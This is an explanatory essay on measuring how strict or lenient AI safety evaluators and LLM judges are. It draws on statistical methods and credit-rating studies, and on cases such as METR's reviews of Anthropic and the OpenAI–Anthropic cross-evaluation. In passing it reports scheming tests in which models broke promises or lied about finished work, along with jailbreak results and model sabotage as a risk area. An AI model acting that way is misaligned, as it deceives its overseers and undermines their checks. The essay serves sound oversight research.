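- *Measurement* is how an agency assesses something. It could judge labour practices by staff turnover or by the number of lawsuits from workers.
- *Weight* is how much each item counts towards the overall rating.

They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. For every pair of agencies, they calculated the scope part of the gap from the categories that only one of the two covered. They then recalculated both ratings on the shared categories with identical weights, so any gap between the recalculated ratings had to come from measurement. They attributed the rest of the total gap to weight.

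On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. These shares are approximate. In an alternative calculation, scope was as important as measurement. Measurement's share also ranged from 17% to 79% depending on the pair of agencies.

The same method works for safety reports. Suppose evaluators A and B each rate one model's risk in several areas from 0 to 10, multiply each rating by a weight, and add up the results. A higher total means more risk.

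| Area | A's rating | A's weight | B's rating | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Hacking | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Sabotage by the model | Not covered | None | 4 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | **11** | | **22** | |

B's total is 11 points higher than A's. Sabotage, which A didn't cover, accounts for 4 of those points. To isolate the effect of measurement, both reports' scores are weighted by the average of their two weights, which is 2.5 for biological weapons and 1.5 for hacking. A and B gave biological weapons the same score, but B scored hacking four points higher, which contributes 4 × 1.5 = 6 points. The remaining point comes from the difference between the reports' weights.

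Leaving out sabotage does not make A lenient if A clearly states that it did so. But if A calls the model safe overall, it claims more than its evidence supports. The difference in weights may be an honest disagreement about which dangers matter most, although it would look more suspicious if A had chosen its weights after seeing the results.

The 6 points from hacking are the most promising place to look for leniency, but they could still come from the test settings. Suppose A capped its tests at 2.5 million tokens and B allowed 50 million. If A repeats its tests with B's cap and its hacking rating rises from 2 to 5, the measurement part falls from 6 points to 1.5, leaving only 1.5 points unexplained.

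Evaluators rarely state in real safety reports how they weighted their findings. Berg and colleagues could estimate the weights agencies used because each agency had rated hundreds of companies, whereas an AI evaluator may have assessed only a few models. It is probably easier to ask each evaluator which results would have changed its verdict.

Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that rated a company well in one category tended to rate it well in others. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. If AI evaluators do the same, five favourable ratings in one report may reflect a single good impression and should count for less than five independent ratings.

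### Comparing two evaluators step by step

Two evaluators who disagree can find out how much of the gap comes from their methods:

1. **Exchange settings and logs.** The settings should include the model version, prompts, tools, number of attempts, token cap and scoring rules. The logs will show whether the model ran out of tokens, cheated, or gave correct answers that the parser missed.
2. **Score both sets of logs under both sets of rules.** This costs little and shows how much of the gap comes from scoring alone.
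3. **Rerun the tests under common settings.** Both evaluators should use the same token caps, try several of them, and repeat each task often enough to measure chance variation. METR, for example, normally runs each task six times.
4. **Let each evaluator revise its verdict.** The new results may settle the disagreement.
5. **Compare what remains across several models or risks.** Only a gap that keeps favouring the same side is a sign of possible leniency.

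Before they start testing, the evaluators can also write down their settings and how large a gap between their results they would ignore. The three institutes discussed this kind of pre-registration after their 2024 trial.

The common settings should be at least as strong as the better of the two originals. If B adopted A's low cap, their scores might match because both missed the same ability.

Evaluators may have good reasons not to share their logs or test questions. Logs from a biological weapons test could be dangerous to share, and private test questions lose their value if they end up in a model's training data. In that case, each evaluator can run its own questions with the other's settings. This is less conclusive because the questions still differ, but it shows how much the settings matter.

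A gap that disappears in the rerun is weak evidence of leniency, since A may not have known that its settings were limiting the model's performance. A's response to the rerun is more informative. If A keeps its favourable verdict after seeing the stronger results, the settings no longer explain the disagreement. If A's settings are repeatedly too weak, always in a way that makes the models look safer, A's choice of method also needs explaining.

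## Estimating how strict each evaluator is

Some disagreement usually remains after two evaluators have matched their settings and rerun their tests. Several methods use it to estimate how strict each evaluator is. Counting the disagreements requires almost no assumptions but shows fairly little. Statistical models can estimate an error rate for each evaluator, but they rely on assumptions that real evaluators may not meet.

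### Counting disagreements

Suppose evaluators A and B each judge whether a developer has given adequate evidence for 20 claims. A finds the evidence adequate for 18 claims and B for 11:

| | B: adequate | B: inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: adequate** | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| **A: inadequate** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | 11 | 9 | 20 |

A and B disagree about nine claims, and A is more favourable on eight of them. If the evidence for each claim is either adequate or inadequate, exactly one evaluator is wrong about each of the nine. They therefore made at least nine errors between them, and one of them made at least five.

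They may also have made errors on the 11 claims where they agree. If one is wrong on such a claim, so is the other, which adds two errors to the total. The true total could therefore be anywhere from 9 to 31.

The calculation used earlier for nine conflicts out of ten is called a sign test. If the evaluators were equally strict, a split of 8 to 1 or more uneven, in either direction, would have a probability of about 4% (p ≈ 0.04). That is some evidence of a difference in strictness, though not overwhelming. If three of A's eight favourable verdicts rest on the same staff survey and count as one, the split is 6 to 1 and the probability rises to about 12.5%.

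As before, the comparison shows only relative strictness, so the table fits several very different accounts of who is at fault:

- If B is right about every claim, A wrongly accepted eight claims and wrongly rejected one. A is lenient.
- If A is right about every claim, B wrongly rejected eight and wrongly accepted one. B is harsh.
- If only three of the claims have adequate evidence, A accepted at least 15 too many and B at least eight too many. Both are lenient.

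### No-knowledge alarms

The same reasoning works for any number of items and for more than two possible verdicts. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops it for LLM judges, which are language models that grade the output or behaviour of other models. The user sets a minimum standard, such as judging at least 60% of the adequate claims and at least 60% of the inadequate ones correctly. A program then checks, for every possible number of adequate claims, whether all the judges could have met the standard. The alarm goes off if there is no number for which they all could have met it.

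For the 20 claims above, a standard of 60% triggers the alarm. A rejected only two claims, so A can have caught at least 60% of the inadequate claims only if there were at most three of them. If there were three, both of A's rejections must have been correct, and B correctly accepted at most 10 of the 17 adequate claims, or 59%. If there were two, one or no inadequate claims, B correctly accepted at most 56%, 58% or 55% of the adequate claims, respectively. So A and B can't both meet the standard.

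If the alarm goes off, at least one judge has fallen below the standard, provided that the questions have correct answers. This holds even if the judges copy each other's mistakes, because the program checks every possible combination of right and wrong verdicts.

The alarm can't identify which judge is at fault. If B is right about everything, A caught only one of the nine inadequate claims, but if A is right about everything, B accepted only 10 of the 18 adequate ones. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) compares the method to a smoke detector, which warns of a possible fire without showing its cause. The absence of an alarm doesn't show that the judges are reliable either, because judges who all fail in the same way don't disagree.

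Corrada-Emmanuel tried the alarm on 25 pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 and a panel of the test's creators each graded every pair, choosing the better answer or calling a tie. The 25 correct verdicts could be divided among "first answer better", "second answer better" and "tie" in 351 ways, and in none of them could both graders have been right at least half the time on all three kinds of pair. Judged against a majority vote of human experts, one grader was right about only one of the four pairs in which the first answer was better, and the other was right about only one of the seven ties.

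The alarm also understates how bad a judge is. The lowest accuracy in this example was 14%, but *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), a companion paper by Corrada-Emmanuel, shows that the alarm would not have gone off for any accuracy standard below about 46%.

Two evaluators of a safety claim may mean different things by "adequate". If so, the alarm shows only that no single answer key makes both of them look competent, and the question itself may need fixing.

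### The many-facet Rasch model

Counting treats all claims alike, although some are borderline and others are clearly good or bad. The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, places the quality of each claim and the strictness of each evaluator on one scale. The many-facet version also allows for differences between criteria and between the steps of a rating scale:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = quality − strictness − criterion − step

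Pₖ is the probability that the evaluator gives rating k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next rating down. The left side is therefore the log-odds of the evaluator giving rating k rather than the one below it. The criterion term is higher for criteria on which good ratings are hard to get, and the step term is higher for steps that evaluators are reluctant to take, such as from "good" to "excellent".

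With one criterion and only two ratings, adequate and inadequate, the last two terms drop out. Suppose a claim has quality 1, A has strictness 0 and B has strictness 2. A's log-odds of accepting the claim are 1, a probability of 73%, and B's are −1, a probability of 27%.

For two evaluators, the estimate comes directly from the table of disagreements. The odds that A accepts a claim are e raised to the power of (quality − A's strictness), and B's odds are the same with B's strictness instead. Dividing A's odds by B's cancels the quality and leaves e raised to the power of (B's strictness − A's strictness). This is also the expected ratio of claims only A accepts to claims only B accepts. The observed ratio was 8 to 1, so the estimated difference in strictness is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.1. Under the model, if B would accept a claim half the time, A would accept it 89% of the time.

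This estimate is very rough because it rests on only nine disagreements. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to about 355, so A may be anywhere from slightly to vastly more favourable than B.

The model also can't measure how strict any evaluator is in absolute terms. If we add 5 to every quality and every strictness, the claim has quality 6, A has strictness 5 and B has strictness 7. The log-odds are still 1 and −1, and every predicted rating stays the same, so no number of ratings can distinguish the two versions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes the same ambiguity in a related model. Analysts usually set the zero point by convention, for example at the average evaluator's strictness. To set it from evidence, they need claims with known answers.

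The model improves on simple counting when three or more evaluators have judged different sets of claims. If A and B share some claims, and B and C share others, the model can compare A with C through B. But it assumes that each evaluator is about equally strict on every claim, and that evaluators judge quality in much the same way, differing only in how high a standard they require.

### Rasch studies of LLM judges

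Several studies in 2026 used the model on LLM judges, which can produce thousands of ratings cheaply. The judges graded essays, online comments and summaries, so the studies' figures don't apply to safety verdicts, but they show how well the method works with plenty of data.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLMs grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. Measuring from the judges' own average instead of the human scores shifted every judge's estimate by the same amount, so the order and the spread stayed the same, as the model predicts.

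All 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether a judge ranks essays much as people do, and it doesn't change if the judge takes 150 points off every essay. A developer who picks an LLM judge because it correlates well with experts therefore learns almost nothing about how lenient it is. Leniency can greatly affect pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite, a strict judge.

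Comparing the judges with human graders helps show whether 219 points is a lot. Sunkavalli also ran 11 of the judges on 1,400 English essays that had each been graded by two trained people. The two people's average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. A range across 11 judges will naturally be wider than a gap between two people, but a fairer comparison of the typical spread still found that the judges' spread was 8 to 15 times the people's.

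An estimate of strictness can also go out of date quickly. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same company, and strictness differed within every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, so switching models would have looked like a sharp decline in the essays, even though they had not changed. Rewording the English grading instructions also considerably changed how the judges ranked by strictness, though rewording the Portuguese ones did not.

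*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) tested whether one figure is enough to describe how strict a judge is. Nine models answered ten questions about each of 70 online comments, and the researchers placed the models on a scale built from the ratings of thousands of people. All nine were more inclined than the median person to see signs of hatefulness. They were especially quick to apply the overall label "hate speech", but generally less inclined to agree that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide than their overall figures would predict. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the model's strictness differed significantly from its overall figure.

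Safety judgments seem to have the same problem. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that agreement between judges depended on the criterion and the type of harm, and concluded that the models don't share a definition of safety. An evaluator could be strict about biological weapons and lenient about sabotage, and a single overall estimate would hide the difference. With enough data, it is better to estimate strictness separately for each kind of risk.

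Judges who agree on average can still make errors on different items. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one Rasch model to 17 LLM judges and another to eight people, all rating the same 1,600 news summaries. Estimates of summary quality from the larger LLM judges and the human experts had a fairly high rank correlation, 0.69, but the correlation for how badly each rating fitted its model was only 0.09. The LLM judges had particular trouble assessing whether a summary was consistent with its source, which is probably the closest of the four criteria to checking a safety claim against evidence.

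### Estimating error rates from agreement

Other methods try to estimate how often each evaluator is wrong, still without an answer key. To do so, they assume independent errors, meaning that when one evaluator is wrong about a claim, the others are no more likely than usual to be wrong about it.

Dawid and Skene proposed the best-known version in 1979, for doctors who had reviewed the same patients' files. As Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues explain in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the program starts with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority verdict. It estimates each evaluator's error rates against that guess, then revises the guess by giving more weight to the evaluators who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. The result can depend on the starting guess, so it is worth trying several.

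A simpler version needs only the rate at which each pair of evaluators agrees. Suppose two evaluators have error rates e₁ and e₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so with independent errors their agreement rate is

a = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

which rearranges to

2a − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

For two evaluators, this is one equation with two unknowns. A and B agreed on 11 of their 20 claims, so a = 0.55 and the product is 0.1. It could be that A is never wrong and B is wrong 45% of the time, or the reverse, or any combination in between that gives the same product.

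With a third evaluator there are three equations and three unknowns. Suppose evaluators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of claims, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then:

- (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂) = 0.48
- (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₃) = 0.32
- (1 − 2e₂)(1 − 2e₃) = 0.24

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So 1 − 2e₁ is 0.8, and evaluator 1 has an error rate of 0.1. Substituting 0.8 into the first two lines gives error rates of 0.2 for evaluator 2 and 0.3 for evaluator 3.

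The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which gives a second solution with error rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Agreement rates alone can't distinguish the two solutions, because reversing every evaluator's verdicts doesn't change how often they agree. Ruling out the second solution requires assuming that the evaluators do better than chance, which is usually reasonable.

The calculation is also sensitive to small changes. With 100 claims, evaluators 2 and 3 could easily agree on 56 instead of 62 by chance, and evaluator 1's estimated error rate would then be about −7%. This impossible result is a useful warning that the sample is too small or that the errors aren't independent. If the errors aren't independent, the verdicts alone may be compatible with any share of adequate claims from none to all, as *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows.

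### False passes and false failures

Estimating how strict an evaluator is requires two error rates: the share of inadequate claims they pass and the share of adequate claims they fail. A single error rate combines both kinds of mistake, so an evaluator who wrongly accepts 20 claims in 100 has the same 20% error rate as one who wrongly rejects 20 in 100, even though only the first is lenient.

An evaluator's error rates on right and wrong answers can differ greatly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested how well models judge whether an answer matches a reference answer. The smallest model accepted about 79% of the wrong answers but rejected only about 12% of the right ones. Its overall error rate would be 19% if nine answers in ten were right, and 45% if half were. A lenient evaluator can therefore look accurate when most of the claims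 it checks are sound.

The agreement equation is misleading here too, because it assumes that an evaluator is equally likely to misjudge adequate and inadequate claims. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell built a method on such equations in 2014. Corrada-Emmanuel pointed out in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) that their solution for independent errors fails for this reason.

The failure can hide leniency. Suppose half of all claims are inadequate, and three evaluators each accept every adequate claim and, independently, half of the inadequate ones. Each evaluator is wrong on 25% of claims. Each pair agrees on all the adequate claims and half of the inadequate ones, or 75% of all claims. From that agreement, the equation estimates each evaluator's error rate at only about 15%. The estimate is too low because the evaluators' mistakes all fall on the inadequate claims, so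 they coincide more often than the equation assumes, which raises agreement and lowers the estimated error rate.

A fuller method estimates both rates for every evaluator, along with the share of claims that are adequate. To do this it uses the whole pattern of verdicts. Three evaluators can produce eight patterns, from all accepting to all rejecting, and once the total is fixed, seven of the eight counts are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns, so a solution is possible:

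| Evaluators | Groups of claims | Unknowns | Independent counts | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 | Yes |

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) gives a formula for three evaluators that narrows the possibilities to two. As before, each is the other with right and wrong swapped.

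The row with two evaluators and two groups comes from Hui and Walter, who worked on medical tests for diseases with no perfect test to compare against. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) describes their idea, which is to give the same two tests to two populations with different disease rates. The second population adds one unknown, its disease rate, and three new counts. For safety verdicts, the two groups could be claims from a developer with a strong record and claims from one with a weak record.

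But Hui and Walter's method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. For evaluators, this means that each one is equally strict with both developers, which may be what is in doubt. The method also performs very poorly when the two populations have similar rates of disease, since the second then adds little information.

### Few evaluators, few models and little overlap

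All these methods need more data than safety assessment usually provides. In the example of A and B, estimating the 8-to-1 ratio to within a factor of two would take about 81 disagreements, or about 180 shared claims at their rate of disagreement. METR's three reviews of Anthropic's reports rated 36 claims in total.

Estimating two error rates for each evaluator takes far more data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* planned a trial that would use Hui and Walter's method to evaluate a cattle tuberculosis test. It found that 50,000 samples would be enough to estimate the share of infected animals that the test detects to within about five percentage points. Fewer safety verdicts might be enough, because inadequate claims are probably more common than infected cattle, but nobody has close to 50,000.

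More complicated methods can also lose their advantage on small samples. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) combined the ratings of five LLM judges in several ways and compared the results with human ratings. On 1,600 news summaries, Dawid and Skene's method had a rank correlation of 0.555 with the human ratings, compared with 0.521 for a plain average. On samples of 50 summaries, the figures were 0.529 and 0.526. With a five-point scale, the method has to estimate 25 probabilities for each judge, and 50 summaries provide very little data for most of them. Ahn's method, a relative of the Rasch model, estimates only five numbers per judge and still reached 0.550.

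A lack of overlap is worse than a small sample because it can make comparison impossible. Suppose A has assessed only OpenAI's models and B only Google's. If A's verdicts are more favourable, A may be more lenient or OpenAI's models may be safer, and the Rasch model fits both explanations equally well. A third evaluator who had assessed models from both companies would make A and B comparable, but only if that evaluator was equally strict with both companies. Reuel and colleagues' collection of benchmark results showed that overlap is rare even for ordinary test scores.

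The easiest way to get more overlap is to have evaluators judge smaller things. Two institutes may share only three or four overall verdicts, but they could each grade the same 300 transcripts of a model's behaviour, sampled from many tests. That would be enough for a useful estimate of relative strictness, and with a third institute it might be worth trying to estimate false passes and false failures. The result would apply only to grading transcripts, though, and an institute that grades individual transcripts strictly could still be lenient in its overall verdict.

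## Testing whether an evaluator is easier on some developers

An evaluator that is lenient with everyone may just have a low standard of evidence. Leniency mainly toward developers that the evaluator depends on, for payment or otherwise, is more worrying. An estimate of the evaluator's overall strictness can't reveal this pattern. Comparing two evaluators across two groups of developers comes closest to detecting it, by checking whether the gap between the evaluators is wider for the group in which one of them has a stake.

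### The client comparison

Suppose two evaluators score the same models for safety on a 10-point scale, where 10 is safest. Some of the developers pay the first evaluator, and none of them pays the second. Their average scores are:

| | Clients' models | Other models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid evaluator | 7.8 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Unpaid evaluator | 6.1 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| **Gap between evaluators** | **1.7** | **0.5** | **1.2** |

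The paid evaluator scores its clients' models 1.7 points higher than the unpaid evaluator does, but scores other models only 0.5 points higher. It therefore favours its clients by an extra 1.2 points. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences.

The subtraction removes two innocent explanations. If the paid evaluator habitually adds half a point to every score, both gaps grow by half a point and the difference between them stays the same. If clients' models really are safer and both evaluators notice this, both raise those models' scores equally and neither gap changes. The unpaid evaluator doesn't have to be accurate. If it marked every model two points too low, both gaps would be two points too wide and the result would still be 1.2.

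This comparison does not remove effects that change one evaluator's scores more for clients than for other developers. Better access is the hardest case. A client may show its evaluator safeguards that outsiders never see, and if those safeguards are good, a higher score is justified. The table is consistent with clients' models being 1.3 points safer, the paid evaluator measuring that correctly, and the unpaid one missing most of it.

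The unpaid evaluator may also be biased. The table would look the same if that evaluator distrusted the kind of company that hires auditors and marked such companies down by 1.2 points, or if the paid evaluator scored its clients fairly and their rivals too harshly. Developers may also choose an evaluator whose methods already suit their models, in which case it would have given them higher scores even without being paid. Assigning auditors at random would deal with that last problem.

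Chance can also produce a difference between clients and other developers. If the gap between the two evaluators has a standard deviation of about one point across developers, then with six clients and six others, a difference of 1.2 points would be about twice the standard error, which is just enough to take seriously. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points equally well would take about 89 developers of each kind. Several models from one developer add less information than the same number from different developers, because an evaluator's attitude to a developer probably affects how it scores all of that developer's models.

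### What happened when rating agencies changed who paid

Credit ratings provide the best evidence that this comparison works. Moody's began charging bond issuers for their ratings in 1970. Its competitor S&P charged investors instead, and began charging issuers only in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

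Before S&P's switch, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which cut the issuer's borrowing cost by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

The design compares S&P's ratings before and after its stake changed, and uses Moody's ratings to account for everything else that changed in those years. If bonds in general had become safer, Moody's ratings should have risen as well. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. We wouldn't expect that pattern if S&P had relaxed its standards for some unrelated reason or started copying Moody's.

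Jiang and colleagues needed no default data for this, but the ratings alone can't show whether S&P was too strict before 1974 or too lenient afterwards. They do show that its ratings depended on who was paying, which doesn't indicate whether a company will repay its debts.

An evaluator may also favour companies in which its shareholders have invested. Two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) found in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P to bonds from companies in which these two shareholders had important investments. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment.

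### Comparing ratings of the same company

Indian regulators made a more detailed test possible in 2010, when they required rating agencies to disclose what share of their income from each client came from services other than ratings, such as consulting. In *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, Baghai and Becker (2015) matched these disclosures to ratings of 7,083 companies from 2010 to 2015. Only 473 of the companies had bought such services from an agency that rated them.

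Companies that bought these services had ratings about three notches better than others in their industry, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+. Much of that difference could have causes other than favouritism, since large, healthy companies may buy more consulting. Baghai and Becker therefore looked at companies that several agencies had rated in the same year, and compared the rating from the agency that sold them other services with the ratings from agencies that didn't. The difference fell to 0.3 notches. Looking only at clients' average ratings would have overstated the favouritism about tenfold.

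An increase of one standard deviation in non-rating fees was associated with ratings a further 0.24 notches higher. Past payments seemed to matter more than current ones, though the data covered few years.

None of this required default data, but it left open the possibility that an agency may rate a company it advises higher because it has learned of strengths that other agencies can't see. Baghai and Becker therefore checked which companies defaulted. Among companies with the same rating, those that had paid for other services had a one-year default rate about one percentage point higher, against an average of 3.8% for the whole sample. If the agencies had been rewarding hidden strengths, those companies should have defaulted less often. The remaining possibility is that companies bought consulting from agencies that already underestimated their risk. Baghai and Becker couldn't rule this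 out but thought it implausible.

*Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) also relied on default data. Companies that had been with a rating agency for longer had better ratings than similar companies, but did not default less often. The benefit was larger for companies with more incentive to manipulate the information they gave the agency or to press it for a better rating. So a long relationship can produce leniency even if fees don't change, partly because the company learns what the agency wants to see.

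Researchers could show without data on defaults that a stake affected the ratings, but they needed that data to show that the better ratings were undeserved. AI evaluators can currently attempt only the first.

### Strict evaluators can still have favourites

Evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate are not always more lenient. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that issuers pay. Of those three, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Only the accuracy comparisons required data on outcomes such as defaults.

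These results are compatible with those from the 1970s, because an evaluator can be strict overall and still favour its clients. If the paid evaluator in the example had scored every model two points lower, it would have given 5.8 to clients' models and 4.5 to the others. It would be stricter than the unpaid evaluator on both groups, but the extra favour to clients would still be 1.2 points.

Egan-Jones also shows why the comparison evaluator needs checking. Investors who own a bond may want it rated highly, while those betting against it may want a low rating. In 2013, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sanctioned Egan-Jones for falsely stating that it didn't know which securities its clients held. On at least three occasions, its founder and main analyst had learned which way a client was betting.

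*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (Tang, Peytcheva and Li) tested how knowing a client's financial interest affects ratings, using business students in the role of analysts. The students gave higher ratings when an important client stood to gain from a rise in the company's value, and lower ones when the client stood to gain from a fall. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which may have helped investors get around rules that penalise holding risky bonds.

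This matters for proposals to change who pays AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that it might be better for insurers or regulators to pay them than for developers to, and reason that insurers profit from measuring risk accurately. That reasoning seems right, but they acknowledge that the evidence is limited. Changing the payer may also introduce a new bias.

### Access and national interest

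Money is probably not the most important thing AI evaluators have at stake. METR is funded by donations, which it does not accept from employees of the leading AI companies. It takes no payment for its assessments, so a comparison based on fees would always count it as the unpaid evaluator.

But METR depends on developers for access to unreleased models and internal records, and it uses a significant amount of free computing from them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe their models risk losing it. That loss would be serious for an evaluator that specialises in confidential evidence.

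METR, unusually, acknowledged in its report on AI agents inside four companies that its need for good working relationships had affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. Companies could withdraw silently, and METR set itself a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

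METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is usually good practice. Doing so would make its assessments lenient only if METR demanded more support for unflattering claims than for flattering ones. METR's choice not to compare the companies is a more direct problem here, because an outsider would need such comparisons to check whether METR favours any of them.

The terms also vary between assessments. In its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. In October, Anthropic could veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but made no redactions, and METR changed only minor wording and some methodological details. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of AI research, although METR could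 freely state its main conclusions and say that important evidence was missing.

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access can still disagree with it. In November, METR found that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold, a conclusion the company might well have preferred to avoid. But we can't tell from one finding how METR would have judged the same evidence if it had never needed Anthropic's cooperation again.

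Rules on independence address money more easily than access. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators avoid significant commercial ties and any payments "or other rewards" that depend on the outcome. Continued access would arguably be such a reward if a developer renewed it only after favourable reports.

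*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sensibly recommends letting evaluators report insufficient evidence as a finding in its own right, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information. It also warns that political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to identify than financial ones, which disclosure and recusal can help manage. A government institute may want its own country's models to look good and a rival country's to look bad. An organisation whose staff believe that AI is extremely dangerous may lean towards alarming verdicts whoever built the model.

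### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on both companies' public models. This setup is almost ideal for the client comparison, because each company had an obvious stake in its own models. If both had scored all the models on the same scale, the subtraction would have given the companies' combined favouritism toward their own models, but not each company's share.

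Neither company consistently ranked its own models first. OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were slightly better than its o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user's message conflicted with them. OpenAI also ran 13 tests for scheming, such as breaking a promise or lying about finished work, and repeated each scenario 100 times. Its o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 schemed least, its o4-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4 schemed more, and OpenAI reported "almost no difference between providers".

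Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most of the dimensions it tested, according to a summary, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. VentureBeat reported that both companies found general chat models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, easier to misuse than reasoning models.

Their results for o4-mini look more like favouritism, because each company's own models did better in its tests. In OpenAI's tests, o4-mini resisted jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules, better than the Claude models did. In Anthropic's tests, o4-mini was much more willing than the Claude models to help with simulated misuse. But OpenAI tested resistance to disguised requests, while Anthropic's simulated users often asked directly, with little persuasion. A model can be good at spotting tricks and still too willing to answer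 a plain request, so both findings may be correct.

The companies' methods could also have biased the results even if the companies did not want to favour themselves. OpenAI's automatic grader made more mistakes on the Claude models, often by marking a polite redirection as a failure to refuse. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI concluded that these mistakes caused most of the apparent difference between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on one jailbreak test. OpenAI would have had little reason to publish this conclusion if it were determined to make itself look good.

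Other features of OpenAI's tests worked against its own models. OpenAI had developed almost all the scheming scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its smaller reasoning models, which may have different weaknesses from Claude. In Anthropic's tests, Claude models did much of the scoring, which could have favoured Claude. Most of these tests also used a text format that didn't follow OpenAI's recommendations for its models, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

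An evaluator's familiarity with its own models is another form of better access. Even if the two companies had used a common scale and found a large gap, part of that gap could have come from each company knowing how to get good behaviour from its own models. OpenAI warned against treating the results as exact comparisons for much the same reason.

### The dispute over DeepSeek V4

The US government's more obvious stake in evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, is national interest. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in May that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models. By DeepSeek's figures, it was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out only about two months earlier.

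Most of the dispute seems to be about which tests to count. On six of CAISI's benchmarks, covering science, mathematics and a widely used set of programming tasks, DeepSeek V4 averaged 88% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87%. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. On a set of hacking challenges, V4 scored 32% and Opus scored 46%, though V4's score was estimated from a subset of the results. DeepSeek's report included neither test.

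CAISI took several steps that make deliberate harshness less likely. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science benchmark to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Choosing the tests in advance prevents an evaluator from picking them to suit the results, but the evaluator could still choose tests on which American models were already likely to do well.

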